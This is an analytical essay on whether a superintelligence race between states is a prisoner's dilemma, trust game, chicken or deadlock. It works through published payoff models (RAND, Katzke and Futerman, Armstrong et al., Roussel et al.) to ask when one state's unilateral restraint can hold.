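# Is a superintelligence race an equilibrium states would prefer to exit, and can one state's restraint hold?

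## The question and the game theory it needs

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. In a superintelligence race, two or more states, or two or more firms, each try to build it first. Racing here means developing as fast as possible and accepting the extra risk. Restraint means any choice not to race, such as a pause, in which work on capabilities stops, or pacing, in which capabilities advance no faster than safety. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where pacing lets companies keep training models but gives them enough time to align and safeguard each one. Restraint is unilateral when one state holds back and no agreement binds the other.

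The first question is whether such a race is a trap, in which each state does the best it can given what the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The second is whether one state can stop racing, and not resume, without waiting for the other to stop.

### The argument for racing and the reply

The usual argument against restraint is that if one state stops and its rival does not, the rival wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

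The argument rests on two assumptions, which *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to undermine even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that states know this and put their own survival first. If both are right, arriving second is intolerable. A state's first-mover advantage is the difference between what it gains by arriving first and what it gains by arriving second.

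The reply is that if both states race, both may lose. A nuclear warhead damages the adversary, but a superintelligence that no one controls would also threaten the state that built it. This is the central point of *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven. Katzke and Futerman add that the assumptions behind the argument for racing make this danger worse. A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of the great powers could also overwhelm its maker's forces, and a state in a hurry has less time to learn how to control it.

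This reply does not settle the matter. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a situation in which Washington and Beijing both understand the danger and race anyway, because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. But a shared risk still falls on the state that takes it, so sharing the risk is not enough to justify racing. Ignoring that risk makes sense if the state's own racing adds little to the danger its rival is already creating, or if losing to the rival is about as bad as catastrophe.

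Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example of a state that does rank defeat that low. In their example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that if it does not build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will. It considers Chinese dominance no better than loss of control, so it builds. But the 20 percent is a guess about what China will do, and China's choice depends on what it expects the United States to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another in this way.

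### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A game has players, who make the choices, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how much each player wants each outcome, for whatever reason. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that each choose to advance or pause. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4 to a country that holds it alone, or 2 to each if they finish level. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause therefore gives each country (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a mutual race gives each (1 − 0.4) × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A country that advances alone gets 3.2, and the other gets 0.6. Gan chose these values for illustration, and no evidence establishes how much a government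 values survival or control.

A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given the other player's choice. In Gan's example, advancing is the best reply to a pause, since 3.2 is more than 2.5, and also to an advance, since 1.0 is more than 0.6. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best reply to the others, so no player gains by changing its choice alone. The only Nash equilibrium here is the mutual race, which gives each country 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would each get from a mutual pause.

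A race is an equilibrium states would prefer to exit if mutual racing is stable and both sides rank mutual restraint above it. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe the United States and China as possibly stuck in this position. If mutual racing were not stable, one state could leave it on its own, and if either state preferred the race to mutual restraint, the two would have nothing to agree on.

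When players move in turn, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that the player who made it would never carry out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every threat or promise would be worth carrying out whenever it came due.

A threat to rejoin a race becomes less credible as a mutual race becomes more dangerous. Suppose country A has paused and threatens to restart if it sees country B advance. With Gan's numbers, A would carry out the threat, because restarting gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. B would then get 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it gets by holding back, so it holds back. If the chance of catastrophe in a mutual race rises from 40 to 60 percent and nothing else changes, restarting is worth only 0.4 × 3 − 0.8 = 0.4 to A, less than the 0.6 it gets by waiting. The two strategies still form a Nash equilibrium, because B would hold back if it believed the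 threat, and A would never have to act. But the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect, because A does better by waiting once B has advanced. If B foresees this, it advances and gets 3.2.

### States as players, and firms

Most work on the geopolitical race treats each state as one player. Abraham and her co-authors leave out firms' tactics and assume that countries guide the choice of speed, since a government can always speed up development by moving resources away from reducing risk. Roussel and colleagues model only two states because so few places have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise treats the United States and China as the two main actors.

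A model with one player per state leaves out conflicts of interest within the state. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in control of a superintelligence would gain enormous power over their own country. Those people might therefore want a race that is bad for the state as a whole.

Much of the recent mathematics is about firms. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a disaster matters to a firm only because it ends the firm's profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to sustain pacing if they also counted wider losses to society. A government that values its citizens' lives has more to lose than a company, which favours restraint. Other differences favour racing. A firm that comes second loses profits, while a state that comes second may fear subordination to its rival. A government can also slow all the firms in its country at once,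 but no authority can do the same to the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to competition between those two states, but each result needs checking against these differences.

### Four games

In the simplest version of the race, two states each choose once whether to race or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. How each state ranks the four possible outcomes determines what kind of game it is. In the table, 4 is best and 1 is worst, and the first number in each pair is state A's.

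| Game | Both hold back | Only A races | Only B races | Both race | Is mutual racing an equilibrium? | Would both prefer mutual restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Trust game | 4, 4 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | No | Yes |
| Deadlock | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | Yes | No |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Both states would prefer that neither raced, but promises to stop are hard to trust because each state would gain by breaking its own. Ending the race therefore requires changing the payoffs, for example through inspections backed by a penalty. Gan's original example is a prisoner's dilemma.

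In a trust game, each state does best by holding back if the other holds back and by racing if the other races. Writers also call this game a stag hunt, a coordination game or a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, and both states prefer the one in which they hold back. Neither wants to cheat on a pause that the other is keeping, but doubt about whether the other will keep it can push them into a race.

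Katzke and Futerman argue that the superintelligence race is a trust game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is better when *p* is above one in nine. With the numbers in the table, *p* has to be above one in two, so restraint can require a good deal of trust even in a trust game.

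It is hard to tell a trust game from a prisoner's dilemma from what the players say. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange from January 2026 in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered, and Amodei agreed. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma could honestly give the same answer, because he also prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. To distinguish the two games, the interviewer would have to ask whether a player would stay stopped once the others had stopped and nobody could prevent him from pulling ahead.

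In chicken, each side wants to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races. Mutual racing is the worst outcome for both, and either could do better by holding back alone. In two of the equilibria, one state races and the other gives way, so each side gains by convincing the other that it cannot stop. In a third, both choose at random. With the table's numbers, each then races half the time, and both race in one case out of four. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches chicken to brinkmanship and the prisoner's dilemma to capability races. The two games can be close. In Gan's example above, raising the risk of a mutual race to 60 percent was enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into chicken.

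In deadlock, both states prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so the race is stable and neither wants to exit it. A government that expects large benefits from AI and sees little danger could well rank the outcomes this way. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has deadlock payoffs in each round: each player gets 2 if both develop unsafely and only 1 if both develop safely. But risk builds up over the rounds. Across the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Once the chance of disaster passes about 13 percent, both do better with mutual safety, even though the payoffs in each round have not changed.

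In the table, both states rank the outcomes the same way, but real governments may rank them differently. Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the danger they perceive, so one government may see a trust game where the other sees deadlock.

### Three ways one state's restraint can hold

A state's restraint can hold on its own if holding back is its best reply even to a rival that keeps racing. This requires the state to rank being the only one to hold back above a mutual race. In the table, only chicken meets that condition. Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a loss of control must be for a state to pause if its rival pauses, and how bad it must be for the state to pause even if its rival races. Above the second threshold, a state will hold back without trust or inspections. It may still lose to a less fearful rival, and it still faces whatever danger that rival creates.

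Restraint can also be matched, when a rival sees it and stopping becomes the rival's best reply. *Racing to Ruin* gives an example with two firms. Both advance at the same speed until they stop for good, and each sees at once if the other has stopped. Progress raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that would end the profits of both. Eventually the firms reach a level of technology at which either would choose to stop if the other's technology stayed frozen. If one firm stops at that point, its technology is frozen, so the other has no reason to go on. Each firm can foresee this response, so it can stop first without falling behind. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no subgame-perfect equilibrium carries the technology beyond this level.

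That result depends on the rival seeing the stop and preferring to follow it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a visible stop only shows the rival that it can race ahead unopposed. One side can provide this visibility on its own. Amodei committed Anthropic, without waiting for other companies, to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. That does not slow development, but it would make a later slowdown easier for others to check.

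Finally, a state can hold back within its lead. The leader is the state ahead in capability and the follower is the state behind, and catch-up time is how long the leader could stop completely before the follower drew level. It can be much longer than the lead itself. Gan divides the follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. When the leader halts, the follower's research goes on closing the gap by a fixed amount *a* each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of whatever gap remains, so it contributes less and less as the follower approaches. If the gap is *G* when the leader halts, the catch-up time is

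(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*).

Under this formula, a follower that is six months behind and gets about 80 percent of its progress from diffusion needs twelve months to catch up.

A pause shorter than the follower's catch-up time requires nothing of the follower, but it reduces the leader's lead. Slowing down reduces the lead less than stopping does, and in Gan's model the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. Still, any slowdown that narrows the gap shortens the next pause the leader can take without being caught. Once the leader has used up the catch-up time, it must start moving again or depend on what its rival chooses to do.

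## One-shot games between two equal states

In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game depends on the advantage a state expects from racing and the harm that racing does to both sides.

### The RAND model

Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one. The accelerated pace counts as racing because it gains speed by giving less priority to reducing risk. The baseline counts as pacing rather than a pause because work continues and one of the countries is certain to succeed eventually. Both countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military value. Superintelligence would be more capable than AGI and would probably raise both the prize and the danger, but the algebra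 is the same.

The country that arrives first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*, the gain from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to arrive first. If only one races, the slower one arrives first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either races, both suffer a harm *c*, whichever wins. This harm covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

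If both hold back, each can expect the average of *A* and *B*. Call this average *M*. A country that races alone can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*, which equals *M* + *K* − *c*, where

*K* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

*K* is the racer's extra chance of arriving first, multiplied by the first-mover advantage. The other country loses the same amount, so a country that holds back while the other races can expect *M* − *K* − *c*. If both race, their chances are equal again and each can expect *M* − *c*.

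| Payoff to a state that | if its rival holds back | if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| holds back | *M* | *M* − *K* − *c* |
| races | *M* + *K* − *c* | *M* − *c* |

If its rival holds back, a state that races gains *K* but incurs the cost *c*. If *K* is larger than *c*, it does better to race, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger than *K*, it does better to hold back, and the game is a trust game.

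Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. Then *M* is 6 and *K* is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

| Cost *c* | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3 | Trust game |

With a cost of 1, a state that races while its rival holds back raises its payoff from 6 to 6.6. With a cost of 3, its payoff falls from 6 to 4.6, so neither state wants to break mutual restraint.

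A smaller first-mover advantage works in the same direction as a larger cost. If *B* rises from 2 to 6, *K* falls to 0.8, and a cost of 1 is enough to make the game a trust game. The result therefore depends on how much worse off the second state would be. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not free even a much stronger state from the fear of nuclear retaliation, because nobody could test a disarming first strike in advance and the defender could use decoys or other means of delivery. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that military technology spreads so fast that a temporary lead brings minimal rewards unless the leader uses it to disable its rival permanently. If either argument is right, *K* is small. But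 Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain the power to disarm it will still behave as if *K* were large.

### Danger alone does not stop a mutual race

A state whose rival is racing loses *c* whatever it does, and a further *K* if it holds back. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium at every level of danger, in both the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. It leaves both states worse off than mutual restraint by exactly *c*, because racing by two equal states adds danger without changing either one's chance of winning. A second article in Lawfare makes a related case for a truce, arguing that the closer the contest, the more sense it makes to cooperate so that both powers reach the technology at about the same time. A larger *c* gives both states more reason to want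 the race to end, but no more reason to stop first.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same thing in a model where two states decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and worth *V* to the state that deployed it. Otherwise, each state loses *D* in a disaster. If the second state gets nothing from a success, the state that deploys expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the other expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. The disaster term is the same for both, so it cancels when a state compares going first with coming second. Going first is better whenever *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

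For example, if *π* is 0.8, *V* is 4, *D* is 20 and *I* is 1, the state that deploys can expect −1.8 and the state that waits can expect −4. Each therefore wants to go first, even though both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from a *V* of 1.25, above which going first is better than coming second, to a *V* of 6.25, above which deploying has a positive expected payoff. A worse disaster widens the range. If *D* doubled to 40, the upper end would rise to 11.25 and the lower end would not change.

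This does not refute the trust game, because Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that each state takes its rival's acceleration for granted, while Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race. Comparing −1.8 with −4 leaves out the payoff of zero that both states would get if neither deployed. A state can aim for that outcome only if it has some confidence that its rival will do the same.

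The RAND matrix shows how much confidence a state needs. Let *p* be the probability, in the state's own judgement, that its rival will hold back. Racing gains the state *K* in either case. It costs the state *c* only if the rival would have held back, because otherwise the rival brings on the cost anyway. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *pc* exceeds *K*, or

*p* > *K*/*c*.

With a cost of 3, restraint is the better choice only if the probability *p* that the rival holds back is above 0.53, so a state that thought its rival equally likely to race or hold back would race. With a cost of 16, *p* only has to be just above 0.1. With a cost of 1, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, *p* would have to be above 1.6. That is impossible, so restraint is never the better choice, however much a state trusts its rival.

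Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries need ways to verify each other's conduct, in addition to a shared belief in the danger. The same holds in their repeated version of the game, which also counts returns earned before AGI arrives. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact that would not rely on trust, with common warning signs and enforceable brakes. Brakes that a state could not release on its own would raise *p* in a trust game and remove the option of racing ahead in a prisoner's dilemma.

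### When two racers are more dangerous than one

In the RAND model, one state racing causes as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that a different assumption would change the game, but they do not work out how. The variation that follows is not theirs.

Suppose that both states bear the full cost *c* if both race, but only a fraction *k* of it if one races alone. A state can now reduce the danger by holding back even while its rival races. It gives up *K* and avoids (1 − *k*)*c*, so restraint is the best reply to racing when (1 − *k*)*c* exceeds *K*. If the rival holds back, racing brings a cost of *kc* instead of *c*, so restraint is the best reply to restraint when *kc* exceeds *K*. This table uses the same values of *A*, *B* and *x* as before.

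| *c* | *k* | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 6 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 3 | Trust game |
| 3 | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 3 | Chicken |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 1 | Restraint is always best |

With *c* at 3 and *k* at 0.4, the game is chicken, which the original matrix cannot produce as long as *c* is positive. If one state races, the other gets 3.2 by holding back and 3 by racing, so its restraint is stable without trust. But the racing state takes advantage of that restraint. It gets 6.4, twice as much as the other, and would lose by slowing down.

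The last row is much better for a state that wants to stop alone. Restraint is the best reply to racing, so the state has no reason to resume. It is also the best reply to restraint, so the rival has no reason to exploit the pause. This requires *c* to be more than twice *K* and each state's own racing to add a good deal to the danger. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has a similar case in its comments, where its author replies that if even the loser's AI could cause a catastrophe, a high enough risk would make a pause the only equilibrium.

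Chicken can arise only if *k* is below one half, and there is some reason to doubt that it is. If each racing project had an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, one racer would create a 20 percent risk and two would create a 36 percent risk, making *k* about 0.56. Independent risks always put *k* above one half. It can fall below one half only if the rivalry makes each project more dangerous than it would be alone. Gan's example above assumes this, since one racer adds 10 percentage points of risk and two add 30. This is plausible if a state takes fewer precautions when a rival is also racing. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety.

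A state's view of its rival's safety standards can instead push it toward racing. In Tan's model, a state that considers its own system safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of success. If it puts its own chance at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, and *D* is 20, going first is worth 2 more. Here a greater fear of disaster gives the state more reason to race. Both states can believe that their own system is safer, though at most one can be right.

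### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

In 1978, Robert Jervis analysed the way states threaten one another by arming as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). Writers on AI often pick one label without showing that the other is wrong. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, sees a prisoner's dilemma in military AI because each country speeds up for fear of falling victim to the other. But fear that a rival will race is a reason to race in a stag hunt too. An essay in Fortune (2026) calls AI competition a stag hunt because the United States and China would both gain from trade and from avoiding dangerous mistakes, but mutual restraint also benefits both sides in a prisoner's dilemma. Deciding between the two games requires evidence on whether a state gains by racing when its rival has stopped.

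Katzke and Futerman argue that the decisive military advantage that makes racing attractive also makes it dangerous in three ways. One is that it could lead to war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the other state finishes its project. The rival might not attack if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could win. But a rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, and a project of this size would be hard to hide. A rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves no time for safety.

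The next danger is loss of control. A state could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved very quickly, since otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene. Methods of control are also most likely to fail when AI improves that quickly. The third danger is concentration of power, which could end in a coup by the few people in charge of the superintelligence. In the RAND model, war and loss of control would add to *c*, while concentration of power would reduce *A* because it harms the winner.

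The conclusion that the race is a trust game is sound given its assumptions, and it depends heavily on the assumption that states put survival first. A state that wants only to avoid destruction and domination already has what it wants when both sides hold back. It would gain nothing by winning, so even a small danger in racing makes restraint its best reply to restraint.

It is less clear how much trust restraint requires. Suppose that a race ends in disaster with probability *q*, that a state racing alone always arrives first, and that each state regards domination by its rival as no better than disaster. If safety is worth 10 and disaster 0, mutual restraint gives each state 10, racing alone gives 10(1 − *q*), mutual racing gives half of that, and holding back alone gives 0. Restraint is then the better choice only if *p*, the probability that the rival holds back, exceeds (1 − *q*)/(1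 + *q*). At Katzke and Futerman's example of a 10 percent risk of losing control, a state would need to be 82 percent sure that its rival would hold back. Their own trust-game payoffs require a probability of only one in nine, which corresponds to a *q* of 80 percent. A state might believe the risk was that high if it gave itself a little under a 60 percent chance of getting past each of the three dangers. Their argument can therefore establish a trust game even if the risk of disaster is small, but states could hold back with little trust only if that risk were very large.

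*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (August 2026) drops the assumption that survival comes first and lets states value winning. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. If someone builds it and controls it, the winner gets *W* and the loser gets −*W*. Two racers have equal chances of winning. With probability *q*, the builder loses control and both sides lose *D*. A lone racer can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma while this is positive, and becomes a trust game when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*).

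The post uses this result to answer Hunter Ash's claim that mutual deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". The 50 percent figure is correct if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, but the game changes at 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10 percent or more, but they run companies, and the game is between governments. The post also says that Xi Jinping referred to loss of control in a speech, though this is hard for an outsider to interpret.

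In this model, even a state in a trust game should hold back only if *p* exceeds (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If *q* is 10 percent, the threshold is 1, so the slightest doubt about the rival is a reason to race. The danger *q* has to reach about 18 percent before a *p* of 50 percent is enough. The post is right that a greater fear of losing cannot turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma, since nobody loses to a rival that has paused. But that fear does raise the level of trust a state needs. If *q* is 20 percent and losing is as bad as winning is good, a *p* of 44 percent is enough. If losing is as bad as catastrophe, *p* has to be 80 percent.

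Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a different objection in 2024, which the post quotes. He thought that any government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that economic and military dominance was at stake. In the RAND model, *K* and *c* would then rise together, so a government that became more aware of the danger might be no more likely to hold back. Katzke and Futerman use the same link between prize and danger to reach the opposite conclusion. The link alone doesn't show which conclusion is right, because the game depends on the ratio of *K* to *c*, and nobody has measured either.

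Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a trust game, restraint is rational for a state that is confident enough that its rival will also hold back, but in a prisoner's dilemma it is rational only if there is some outside penalty for racing. Their case therefore depends as much on their second article as on the first. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

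### Could both states prefer the race?

All these arguments depend on mutual restraint being better for both states than a mutual race. In the RAND model this follows from making *c* positive, and Abraham and colleagues call a negative *c* implausible. But the model leaves out the value of early arrival, which could bring benefits such as new medicines. If *c* is 3, and racing brings the technology sooner at a benefit of 3.5 to each state, mutual racing gives each state 6.5 and mutual restraint gives 6, so the game becomes a deadlock.

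In the RAND model, both paths eventually lead to the technology, so the benefit in this example is only the value of having it earlier. This makes deadlock harder to justify than if the benefit were everything AI might do. Deadlock is easier to justify if restraint means a permanent halt, or if the people deciding are in a hurry. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* commented that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives far longer. The author replied that most government decision-makers are not taking this into account.

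Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Brundage, gives another reason to prefer speed: the greatest danger, she argues, is a long period before AGI arrives in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and could miscalculate. A faster and more open race might therefore be more stable than a slow one. Brundage replies that speed is itself dangerous, because rivals in a hurry neglect safety and security, and the consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's argument also depends partly on openness, and states that held back could be open too. If racing makes states more secretive, it would prolong the uncertainty that worries her.

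A state can also end up in deadlock by leaving the danger out of its calculations. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each state values its own capability minus *ψ* times its rival's, where *ψ* measures the strength of the rivalry. According to the paper, states ignore misalignment because it feels distant, while defeat by a rival feels immediate. Each state then always gains by becoming more capable. If both reach the same level *m*, each gets (1 − *ψ*)*m*. When *ψ* is below 1, this payoff grows as both advance, so both states prefer the race, and it leaves them worse off only if we count the risk of catastrophe they ignored. The states' own payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma only when *ψ* is above 1, meaning that each cares more about its rival's capability than about its own.

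In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, whether two states prefer racing to mutual restraint depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. If losing is half as bad as winning is good, and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, both states prefer the race when they put the danger below about 2.7 percent, a situation called deadlock. Between 2.7 and 10 percent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 percent they are in a trust game. If a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, deadlock lasts until the danger reaches 20 percent. Two governments could therefore agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still disagree about whether mutual restraint is better than racing, because they differ on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning.

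One government that prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint is enough to keep both states in the race. It will race whatever its rival does, and in the RAND model the rival then does best by racing too, even if it would much rather both held back.

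## When one state is ahead and the first to arrive gains most

The two states in the RAND model start level, but the earliest formal model of an AI race included gaps between competitors. That model appeared in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that a journal published in 2016. The report examined how much safety competing teams would give up for speed.

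### Trading safety for speed

Each of *n* teams, which could be firms or states, has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

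Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead of the follower by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing safety just below *s* − Δ, which is then also the follower's chance of success. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses no more safety than that. The follower never wins, but the threat that it will overtake limits the leader's safety. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and four races in five end in disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.4, its safety rises to 0.5.

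The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following chances of disaster, averaged over the capabilities the teams might turn out to have.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
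| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk is lower when *μ* is larger, meaning that skill matters more than skipping precautions, and when enmity is lower. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 4, for example, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams skip precautions and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

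In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to give up safety to stay ahead. This is not an argument against inspections under an agreement, which show whether a rival is keeping its promise, because the teams in the model have made no promises.

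Enmity depends partly on how the winner shares the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply the same model to firms that pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose every firm pledges half, and values the donations 80 percent as much as keeping the money. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as 0.56, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.36. The result carries over to states only if the loser can trust the pledge. No court could hold a state with superintelligence to its pledge, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that even a firm might become powerful enough to escape the courts.

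### A leader that holds back alone

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption and find that a leader may then hold back even while the follower races.

Roussel and colleagues model two states, each of which chooses once whether to race or pause. The leader is ahead in capability by Δ. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does. *W* is the first-mover advantage, so the loser does as well as the winner if *W* is 0 and gets nothing if *W* is 1. A catastrophe gives each state −*C*, so a *C* of 1 makes it as bad as a safe win is good. A state that wins after pausing always builds a safe system, while one that wins after racing does so with probability *s*, which they set at 0.85 based on expert surveys.

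If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of arriving first is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/*σ*)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. When *σ* is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory. When it is large, the contest is close to a coin toss. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two states' chances always add up to one, so somebody always builds it. In practice *σ* measures how much luck affects who wins.

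A state that races against a paused rival improves its odds of winning as much as a 0.15 gain in capability would, and gives up 0.15 in safety to do so. With a lead of 0.2 and a *σ* of 0.2, the leader wins 73 percent of the time if both states pause or both race. If only the follower races, the gap shrinks to 0.05, and the leader still wins 56 percent of the time. If only the leader races, it wins 85 percent of the time.

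Each state has two thresholds for *C*. Let *P* now stand for the state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/*σ*, which is 0.75 here. A pause is the state's best reply to a pausing rival when

*C* > *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and its best reply to a racing rival when

*C* > *sW*(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Roussel and colleagues call the second value the unilateral break threshold. Above it, a state does best by pausing even if its rival never pauses. Both thresholds are lower for a state with a better chance of winning, because it has less to gain from extra speed. When *W* is 1, the thresholds are as follows.

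| State | Pauses against a pausing rival if *C* is above | Pauses against a racing rival if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, Δ = 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| Follower, Δ = 0.2 | 1.57 | 3.63 |
| Either state, Δ = 0 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

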